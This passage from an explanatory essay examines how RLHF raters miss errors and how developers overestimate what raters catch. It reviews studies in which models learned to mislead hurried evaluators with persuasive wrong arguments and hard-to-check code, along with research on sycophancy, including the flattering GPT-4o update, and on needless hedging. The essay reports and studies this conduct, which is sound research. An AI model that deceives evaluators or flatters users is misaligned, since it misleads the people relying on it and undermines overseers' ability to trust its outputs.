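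Work on learning values from people's behaviour rather than their ratings is less reassuring. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild mistakes about how people act can lead to very large errors about what they want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar worst case, but also conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the mistake. None of these reassurances apply to the developer in the example, because using a detection rate of 0.65 instead of 0.30 isn't a small mistake.

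### Testing on labels from the same raters

Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data. If the same raters labelled those comparisons, this test can't reveal the problem and may favour the worse reward model.

Suppose again that raters pick the clean answer 44% of the time. A reward model that always scores the clean answer higher will match 44% of their labels on such pairs, while one that always scores the answer with the fake citation higher will match 56%. With correct labels, agreement would be 100% and 0%. Collecting more labels from the same raters only makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

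The difference is also easy to overlook in an ordinary test set. If such pairs make up 5% of the set and both reward models agree with raters on 70% of the rest, their overall scores are 68.7% and 69.3%. Neither score would look alarming, since people often agree with one another at about that rate. To see the difference, the developer would have to score these pairs separately, using labels from someone who had looked up the citations.

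Lang and colleagues' result on ambiguity covers a harder case, in which two reward functions predict the same choices in every comparison the raters could make but give the highest reward to different behaviour. The developer then cannot tell the two apart using those raters' labels, however many they collect.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table shows what changes when some of the simple model's assumptions fail, using the case with $d=0.30$ and $q=0.2$.

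| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Raters who notice the flaw always pick the clean answer | If 10% of them still prefer the flawed one, the break-even rate rises from 0.375 to 0.43 |
| Raters never suspect the clean answer | If they wrongly suspect it 5% of the time, and choose at random when they suspect both, the gap goes from −0.24 to −0.30 |
| Exactly one of the two answers has the flaw | If 10% of answers are flawed, only 18% of random pairs fit this description, so the reward model learns about the flaw from few examples |
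| The answers are otherwise equally good | If the clean answer is better in other ways, $q$ rises and the reward may favour it after all |
| The reward model can recognise the flaw | If it can't tell real citations from fake ones, it rewards or punishes citations in general |

The model also treats all raters as equally likely to notice the flaw. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out in *The Expertise Problem* that expertise varies between raters, and across parts of a task for a single rater, while standard RLHF methods treat all judgments alike. Suppose half of the raters notice a flaw 55% of the time and the other half notice it 5% of the time. The average is still 30%, and pooling their choices still gives a gap of −0.24. If the developer identified the better raters, perhaps through a test with planted errors, and used only their choices, the gap would be 0.58 in favour of the clean answer.

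Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that $d$ stays the same during training. If raters notice a flaw 45% of the time at first, the gap at $q=0.2$ is 0.24 in favour of the clean answer. But as the convincing fakes showed, training can remove the flaws that raters notice and keep the ones they don't. If this lowers the detection rate to 30%, the gap in the next round of ratings will be 0.24 in favour of the flawed answer. A developer who measured $d$ only before training won't know that it has changed.

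## Training experiments with raters who miss errors

Training on human feedback can also make errors harder for raters to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models' outputs before and after RLHF. People accepted far more of the wrong outputs after RLHF. Other researchers have since found serious faults in part of the training setup, so it is doubtful that ordinary RLHF has such a large effect.

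### Separating correct outputs from convincing ones

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

The experiments involved three rewards. True correctness came from an answer key that people had compiled without time limits or, for programs, from an average of 34 tests each. Human judgment was the verdict of an evaluator who had a few minutes to decide. The training proxy was an automatic score used in place of human judgment during training.

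The researchers hired 35 of 45 candidates to evaluate answers to the questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per answer. To evaluate the programs, they hired 10 of 20 candidates, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups were probably more careful than ordinary raters, because the researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round, including some who just agreed with the model. Even so, three minutes was too short to read the passages, which would take most people about 15 minutes.

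For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one task-specific and one general. They fitted the first to people's earlier judgments of arguments about such questions, and the second to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how their student evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest existing tests. This proxy's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at 0.49. If the researchers had assumed that the evaluators would write ten tests and include awkward cases, their proxy would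 have penalized errors that the evaluators actually missed.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The table shows what happened to the evaluators' verdicts.

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
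| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Assuming evaluators rejected every output in which they noticed an error, the detection rate $d$ fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward, from 53% to 30% with the general reward, and from 70% to 52% for programs.

Someone who tossed a coin would be wrong about half the time, so with the task-specific reward the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They probably hadn't just become more trusting. Approval rose by only 6 points while false positives rose by 24, so if about half of the answers were right, evaluators must have accepted correct answers roughly 12 points less often than before. (This is a rough inference that isn't in the paper, because Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

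Most evaluators made more errors, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result. On the questions, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one. On the programs, they rose for 90%, although with only ten evaluators that result is barely significant. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used their full three minutes on the questions whichever model had answered, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

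Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but afterwards they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, yet the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the original model's program. The convincing fake citations in the reward calculation survived training in the same way.

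Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness now improved, and false positives rose much less than they had with the proxies. For programs, this is good evidence that the imperfect proxy caused the damage, since evaluators also became better at judging how sure to be. The comparison is less clean for the questions, because the correctness reward did not depend on the argument and so did not train the model to argue well. Many evaluators answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. This lowers the false positive rate even when nobody has spotted an error.

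### What the sample can support

Wen and colleagues selected the 250 questions for each task based on whether the original and trained models had answered them correctly. Both models were right on 100 questions, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers then reweighted the results to estimate averages for the whole task. The false positive rates therefore rest on about 100 wrong outputs from each model, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a rise of 18 to 24 points. The figures for approval and overall error are less certain because they depend on the reweighting.

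The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Where these models could only learn to sound right, a larger one might learn to answer correctly, or it might just be more convincing. The time limits also matter, because an evaluator with an hour could have read the whole passage. But the limits weren't unusually short, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had even less time for each pair of answers.

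### A partial replication with a different result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated about 88% as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and its reward didn't depend on finding it.

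When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original paper. They also noticed that the trained model chose the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time, so it could improve only its argument for that answer.

The researchers then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. The model apparently learned to earn the reward by answering correctly when this was possible.

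In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so they say the model was no longer gaming the reward. But the original claim didn't require accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while correctness barely changed, and a model stuck near chance could still have learned to write more persuasive arguments. Nobody can tell whether it did, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation in any of their runs.

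Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, although the largest AI companies probably have the resources to avoid it. The critics object that the paper mentions neither the shortened passages nor the missing ones, while claiming to study "standard, innocuous practices". The critics are right on this point, because a reader would have assumed that the model could see the text it was answering questions about.

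The evaluators had the passage, but only for three minutes. The question-answering experiments therefore trained a model against a judge that could check much less than the people the model later misled. The experiments show that arguments good enough to convince such a judge also mislead hurried people, but they can't show that training with a reward model fitted to those people's own ratings would have produced an equally misleading model.

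The programming experiment is better evidence for that, since the researchers modelled its proxy on what evaluators actually did. Chandna and colleagues found flaws there too, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a limit of 384 tokens on the output may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they did not run a corrected version, and they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how much misleading behaviour standard training with hired raters produces.

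### Answers that agree with the user

Raters may reward a wrong answer because they miss the error, or they may notice it and still prefer the answer because it sides with the user. This kind of sycophancy has also appeared in released products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

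In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

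A response that wins 56% of the time, six points above an even split, gets a reward 0.24 higher than its competitor. In the earlier calculation, a gap of that size nearly tripled the share of flawed answers.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Using this version to pick the best of several responses gave more truthful results than using the original. The reward model evidently had some ability to favour truthful responses that its ordinary scores didn't reflect.

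They then had people and reward models choose between a truthful correction of a user's mistaken belief and a well-written response that confirmed it. Both tended to prefer the truth, but they chose the persuasive falsehood in a share of cases that the researchers call "non-negligible". However, Wen and colleagues point out that the persuasive responses in this test came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive. The test therefore shows how raters respond to a skilful falsehood, but doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

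### When agreement is the right answer

A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three collections of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. In a sample of 299 responses, the grader's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched that of the majority of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

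The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Much of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore have been a preference for correct answers. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could still learn from those comparisons to favour agreement in general.

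Chatbot Arena looks worse, because its users favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Wen and colleagues had trained their general reward model on votes from the same site. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so some were presumably choosing between a response that took their side and one that didn't. Users in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no preference for agreement. They also made different claims, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of raters alone.

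None of these comparisons reveals whether the rater knew that the user was wrong, and better fact-checking would help only a rater who didn't.

Truthfulness can also fall after training on preferences for reasons that have little to do with the reward. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's data and tested them on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, but most of the drop came in the first step, when the models learned to imitate the preferred responses. Imitating mediocre text might have lowered accuracy even if raters had caught every error in it.

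### The missing predictions

These experiments provide evidence that training can exploit what raters miss, most clearly for programs. None of them measured what developers had expected raters to catch. Wen and colleagues came closest by observing evaluators in a pilot instead of guessing about them, but their paper doesn't record what they would have guessed.

Wen and colleagues warn that developers may overlook the problem because a persuasive error can also fool a developer who spot-checks a few outputs. The curse of knowledge is different because it affects a developer who has seen the answer key and finds the errors obvious.

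With the weight of 0.40 from the picture experiment, such a developer would expect evaluators to accept 39 of every 100 wrong answers after training with the task-specific reward. They accepted 65. A developer without the curse who measured the false positive rate before training and assumed it wouldn't change would expect 41. The two developers would make almost the same prediction for different reasons, so nobody could tell, even from a written record of the prediction, which of them was under the curse.

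## What developers' own records of feedback collection show

Developers rarely publish what they expected of raters before the ratings came in. OpenAI has published some of the most detailed first-hand accounts of collecting feedback, covering its work on summaries, InstructGPT and a ChatGPT update it later withdrew. These accounts describe the instructions, the ratings and the researchers' explanations fairly well, but readers mostly have to infer what the researchers had expected.

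### Summaries that copied their source

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and posts from the website Reddit. Raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to up to 60,000 of these choices. The fine-tuned GPT-2 copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

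The instructions, only a few lines long, described a good summary as useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the text. Raters were not told to penalise copying, so those who followed the instructions exactly had good reason to like copied sentences, which are seldom inaccurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind of text themselves, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

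Ziegler and colleagues concluded that there was a "mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn" and what raters had judged. They suggested that copying was the easiest way for the model to be accurate, and that raters could work quickly by mainly checking for copying. They also blamed their own method of having raters judge new outputs continuously while the model trained, because this made quality control harder and they failed to catch the problem.

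The researchers may have taken it for granted that a summary should rephrase its source. Specialists distinguish "extractive" summaries, which copy, from "abstractive" ones, which rephrase, and Ziegler and colleagues discuss earlier work on the difference. A rater who had never heard of this distinction wouldn't know to penalise copying. But the researchers may instead have failed to foresee how much the model would copy, or may not have decided how much was too much, and neither would count as overestimating the raters. The raters probably noticed the copying, since the researchers think some of them used it as a quick sign of accuracy, but they seem to have lacked a criterion for penalising it.

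In another part of the project, raters could have seen a problem before the researchers did. The model was learning to continue stories cheerfully when a bug reversed the reward. Raters had been told to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, as a worker at Toyota can stop the production line.

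### Closer contact with raters

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the next project, which involved many of the same researchers. It quotes the mismatch reported in the 2019 paper and explains how the researchers changed the way they collected feedback in response. They now sent raters comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. Before drafting instructions, they did many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters and discussed their disagreements.

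New raters went through paid training. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. They earned an hourly wage and could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours. The written instructions list qualities such as clarity and accuracy in rough order of importance, but describe the trade-offs between them as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

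Raters also scored some summaries from 1 to 7, and a few of them tried out the scoring instructions before the rest began. Stiennon and colleagues don't list what confused these raters, but the instructions reflect one difficulty. On the accuracy scale, a summary with any unsupported statement gets at most a 5, and one with none gets a 7. If raters don't know when to give a 6, a note refers them to a list of common questions.

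Raters wrote down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the post, which protected them from a curse of knowledge of their own. For example, one man had summarised his post as "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could mean a date with his partner or with someone new. The post makes clear that it was someone new, so a rater who had already read it might not notice the ambiguity. Stiennon and colleagues found that writing down an interpretation first revealed such ambiguities.

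Agreement between raters and researchers improved greatly. The table shows the figures for Reddit summaries in both projects. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two, so the numbers in brackets are rescaled to put chance agreement at 0 and complete agreement at 1. Neither paper includes this calculation.

| Agreement | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
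|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Researchers with one another | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| Raters with one another | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |

Researchers agreed with one another about as often as before, and raters now agreed with researchers about that often too. The 77% figure somewhat overstates raters' agreement with researchers, because it covers summaries from a single model. Stiennon and colleagues estimate it at 73% across all the training data. They also changed several things at once, and dropping the raters who disagreed would have raised agreement even if the training had taught the raters nothing.

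How the raters judged copied text is better evidence that their standard changed. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, raters rated simple copying of Reddit posts poorly. The new raters still preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries, but when the researchers checked those judgments, they generally agreed. So part of the apparent mismatch in 2019 may have come from weak human-written news summaries.

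The 2020 paper also contains a rare statement of what developers thought people would notice. In a passage on future risks, Stiennon and colleagues describe an inaccurate summary of a news article as "easy to notice (one simply has to read the original article)". Hosking and colleagues later measured low detection rates for misstated prompts, which makes this look optimistic. But the remark gives no number and contrasts summaries with harder tasks such as driving, so it isn't a prediction about hired raters.

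One of their tests comes close to measuring what raters notice, although its purpose was to check the reward model. Some raters made small edits to improve summaries, and others then compared the two versions. The second group preferred the edited version 84% of the time, or 76% when the edit had made the summary shorter. Small flaws were therefore fairly visible to raters who could see a better version of the same summary, but raters who compare two unrelated answers don't have that help.

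OpenAI kept this approach in its next summarisation project. According to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and the first rater could reply.

### What screening by agreement can hide

When Ouyang and colleagues screened raters for InstructGPT, they aimed for at least 75% agreement with their own judgments and a score of 6 out of 7 for written answers. However, they treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

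A candidate could pass this test and still miss an important flaw every time. If 5% of the pairs of answers involved an invented citation, someone who got all of those wrong but agreed with the researchers on 80% of the rest would score 76%. Ouyang and colleagues don't report whether the test contained such pairs. If the researchers had overlooked an invented citation, a candidate who caught it would have lost marks.

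The researchers' later figures are also a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill. Raters who passed the screening agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a separate group hired from the same suppliers without screening agreed 77% of the time. To save money, they had only one rater judge most comparisons, so they could seldom check whether raters disagreed about a particular answer.

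Ouyang and colleagues amended the instructions during the project, both because parts were confusing or inconsistent and because the researchers had "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". The second reason suggests that they hadn't fully settled their criteria at the start, which is a different problem from assuming that raters already knew them.

The researchers report that they first asked raters to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content. They had evidently expected too much of raters, but they weren't projecting their own knowledge onto them, because they didn't know how people would use the outputs either.

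An instruction to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty, may be a better example of the curse. The finished model sometimes hedged when the answer was fairly clear. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect that raters rewarded hedging because of the instruction. If so, the researchers had asked for caution without explaining when it was out of place, perhaps because that seemed obvious to them.

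This explanation is only a suspicion, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test it by training on ratings collected with a different instruction. The Hillary Clinton example in their final guidelines rules out the hedge "It's not totally clear", but they don't say whether they added the example after seeing the model hedge.

All 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. But people can misread an instruction without finding it unclear, as the experiments with pictures of dogs showed. The researchers also generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, which helps only if raters recognise what they don't know. A rater who has never heard of invented citations, for example, has no reason to skip an answer that contains one.

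### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the third case, the feedback came from ordinary users of ChatGPT instead of paid raters. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the following days, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention any warning signs before the release. OpenAI describes those signs in a longer post from 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

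The table shows what OpenAI's checks found before the release, according to the longer post.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
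| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials go well, and to add tests for sycophancy.

Some internal testers had sensed a flaw that didn't show up in users' ratings. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI expected too much of the people giving feedback. The testers hadn't identified the flaw, so they had no knowledge of it that they could wrongly assume users shared. The users may also have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it.

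OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The curse could have played a part if the people who made the decision assumed that users would also recognise flattery and dislike it, so that good ratings ruled it out. OpenAI doesn't report any such assumption. The only expectation it reports is that the change would be "fairly subtle", which is why it didn't announce the update in advance. It therefore seems to have underestimated, rather than overestimated, how much users would notice.

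### Specialists and written rubrics

Developers can also give the judge, often another AI model, a rubric that lists criteria for a particular prompt, so that the reward depends less on a rater's overall impression. Someone still has to think of the criteria, and how developers check a rubric affects whether it catches what raters miss.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to medicine and science. Rubrics written by people are scarce in these fields, so the researchers had language models write them from reference answers. Each rubric has 7 to 20 items, which the model labels essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and a response's score on the rubric serves as the reward. Expert knowledge enters through the reference answer. A good reference answer shows what a response should contain, but not necessarily every way it could go wrong. The rubric will include an item about made-up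 citations only if its writer, human or model, anticipates them.

Other methods infer rubrics from people's choices. For each pair of responses people have compared, the method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics by default and checks whether they support the original preference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a rubric writer and a judge to predict which response people preferred. Both methods treat the preference labels as correct, so they can also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

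Suppose a rater preferred an answer with two fake citations to one with none. The criterion "supports its claims with specific sources" matches that choice and passes the check. The criterion "cites only articles that exist" contradicts the choice and fails, although it is the one the developer needs. The developer can read a rubric, unlike an ordinary reward model, so she may notice that a criterion is missing. Here, already knowing about the flaw would help her notice.

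Some developers have specialists guide the rubrics. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, for tasks whose answers can't be verified automatically. A specialist knows more than a lay rater about what can go wrong, but may leave out criteria that seem too obvious to write down. The algebra teachers with the most mathematical training misjudged pupils' difficulties in a similar way. The comparison is only suggestive, because an AI judge may need different things spelled out than a pupil or a rater does.

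### Explanations written after the flaw was known

All three cases come from one company, and the researchers Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano worked on the 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers, so the cases are not independent samples of how developers behave. The same group supervised raters more closely in 2020 because it had been disappointed in 2019.

The cases are also a selected group. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had complained. Nobody writes about a flaw that neither raters nor developers notice, and developers have little reason to publish a case in which they judged their raters correctly. These records can show that raters and developers sometimes apply different standards, but not how often this happens or how often developers expect too much of raters.

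Hindsight makes the explanations less reliable. OpenAI wrote that, "looking back", the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". Before the release, the hint was only that some testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI doesn't mention how often testers had felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. If they often had, trusting the user trial was more reasonable than it now appears.

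Readers face the same problem. Anyone who knows that the model learned to copy will immediately notice that the 2019 summarisation instructions don't mention copying. This may have been much less obvious to researchers who hadn't yet seen the model do it. The instructions are still more useful evidence than the explanations, because the researchers wrote them before they knew the outcome. But the instructions don't show whether the researchers thought copying was too obvious to mention or hadn't thought of it.

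## Methods for testing and correcting developers' expectations of raters

A company can test whether its developers expect too much of raters by having each developer write down, before rating begins, how often she expects raters to detect each flaw she knows about. Raters who don't know about the flaws then judge outputs with planted errors, and the company compares their detection rates with the predictions. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI developers, but a company may well have run one privately, since it needs little more than a spreadsheet and a few hundred outputs.

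### A prediction test with 100 planted errors

Suppose a developer puts one invented citation into each of 100 answers and predicts that raters will find 65 of them. They find 30. Her projection weight is then

$$w = \frac{0.65-0.30}{1-0.30} = 0.5$$

Another 100 planted errors would probably give a slightly different count. If the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 22% to 40% for the detection rate and 0.42 to 0.55 for $w$. But when ten raters judge ten errors each, the results aren't independent, because a careful rater finds far more of her errors than a careless one. With a correlation of 0.2 between the same rater's results, the intervals widen to 18% to 46% for the detection rate and 0.35 to 0.58 for $w$. The developer was too optimistic at every value in these ranges, but using more raters with fewer planted errors each would show more precisely by how much.

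Raters also need to judge some clean answers, so that the company can count false alarms. Suppose they wrongly report an error in 8 of 100 clean answers. If they only tick a box for "contains an error", some of their 30 ticks on the flawed answers will be just as groundless, and the real detection rate is about 24%:

$$d = \frac{0.30-0.08}{1-0.08} \approx 0.24$$

The company can avoid this correction by asking raters to highlight what they think is wrong and counting only the highlights on the false reference.

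The share of flawed answers also matters, because raters who find a fake citation in half of the answers will soon start looking for them. Planting 100 errors at a more natural rate of 5% takes 2,000 answers. At three minutes an answer and $15 an hour, that costs $1,500, compared with $150 for a set of 200 in which half are flawed. A company could instead add the flawed answers to rating work it is already paying for, as long as it removes the ratings of those answers before training the reward model.

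The test also needs a control group of predictors who don't know the flaw, but asking them "how many raters will notice the invented citation?" would reveal it. Loewenstein and colleagues avoided this problem in their picture experiment by telling the uninformed students only that there was a difference. The company can likewise show the control group the answers and say only that each contains an error. If the control group predicts 45%, then 15 of the developer's 35 excess points look like ordinary optimism, and knowledge accounts for the other 20. Measured from that baseline, $w$ is 0.36 instead of 0.5.

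Ideally, the company would recruit colleagues who don't know about the flaw and tell a random half of them about it. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, 16 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect. Detecting effects as small as the 6 to 9 points in the trivia experiments would take about 80 to 175 people in each half, more than most companies could spare. This design also measures only the effect of having learned about a flaw a few minutes earlier. To study the effect of months of familiarity, the company would have to compare the actual developers with other staff, and the two groups also differ in other ways.

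The test should include several flaws, to show whether developers can rank them by how likely raters are to notice each one. Tullis and Feder had to exclude one student who predicted 0% for every trivia question and another who predicted 90% for every question, because identical predictions can't show whether someone can tell easy items from hard ones. A developer who predicts 65% for every flaw would cause the same problem.

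A developer should also write down what she plans to do, such as how many raters to hire and which checks to buy, because a biased estimate doesn't always lead to a worse decision. She might overestimate raters by 35 points and still buy the same ratings. *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Auditors’ Confidence In Going-Concern Judgments* (Anderson, 2011) found that auditors who knew what had happened to a company gave biased estimates of its chances, but found no sign that the bias made them overconfident or changed the audit opinion they would have issued. The comparison of audit opinions included only experienced auditors, so the experiment could have missed an effect.

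### Making people justify their judgment

Auditors are useful subjects for research on the curse of knowledge because they are professionals who often judge past decisions after learning the outcomes. Part of their job is deciding whether a company is a "going concern", able to stay in business for the next year. An auditor who knows that the company later went bankrupt may find it hard to say how healthy it looked beforehand.

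In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, Kennedy tested whether people judge better when they have to justify their judgments to others. She expected this to reduce some biases but not others. What she calls strategic biases occur when people decide, in effect, that more effort isn't worth it. Accountability should reduce these because it makes effort more worthwhile. Data-related biases come from the information in a person's head and how they use it. Accountability shouldn't reduce these, because having to justify a judgment doesn't change what someone knows or remembers.

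Kennedy compared one bias of each type. Recency, the tendency to give the latest information too much weight, was her strategic bias. Accountability eliminated it among MBA students. Professional auditors showed no recency to begin with, perhaps, she suggests, because their job had already accustomed them to justifying themselves. The curse of knowledge was her data-related bias, and accountability reduced it in neither group. (Tullis and Feder cite this research as a test of rewards and punishments, but Kennedy describes a requirement to justify one's judgments, which is narrower.)

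If her account is right, a developer who has to defend a predicted detection rate in a meeting will think harder about the prediction without making it much more accurate. The meeting might even make the developer more confident. The developer's colleagues probably know about the invented citations too, so 65% will sound reasonable to them.

In a later experiment, published in 1995, Kennedy had participants explain why a particular outcome might not occur, and this "counterexplanation" eliminated the curse. Before making her prediction, a developer could similarly list reasons why a rater might accept a fake citation, for example that the journal is real, that the answer has five other references, and that nobody pays the rater for the two minutes a search would take. According to Kennedy, correcting a data-related bias requires new considerations, which this exercise brings to mind and a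 request to be careful does not. However, the evidence is one result about the fortunes of companies, and the developer can list only the reasons that occur to her.

### Why warnings and imagination are weak remedies

Telling people to disregard what they know is even easier, but auditors have trouble doing so. In *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Experienced And Inexperienced Auditors' Relevance Ratings* (2014), Anderson gave 114 auditors the accounts of a troubled chemical manufacturer and asked how likely it was to survive the coming year. A third of them learned that it had gone bankrupt, a third learned that it had survived, and the rest did not learn the outcome. Anderson told the two informed groups to ignore the outcome.

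| What auditors knew | Average estimate of survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the outcome | 60.7% |
| The company went bankrupt | 54.4% |
| The company survived | 67.0% |

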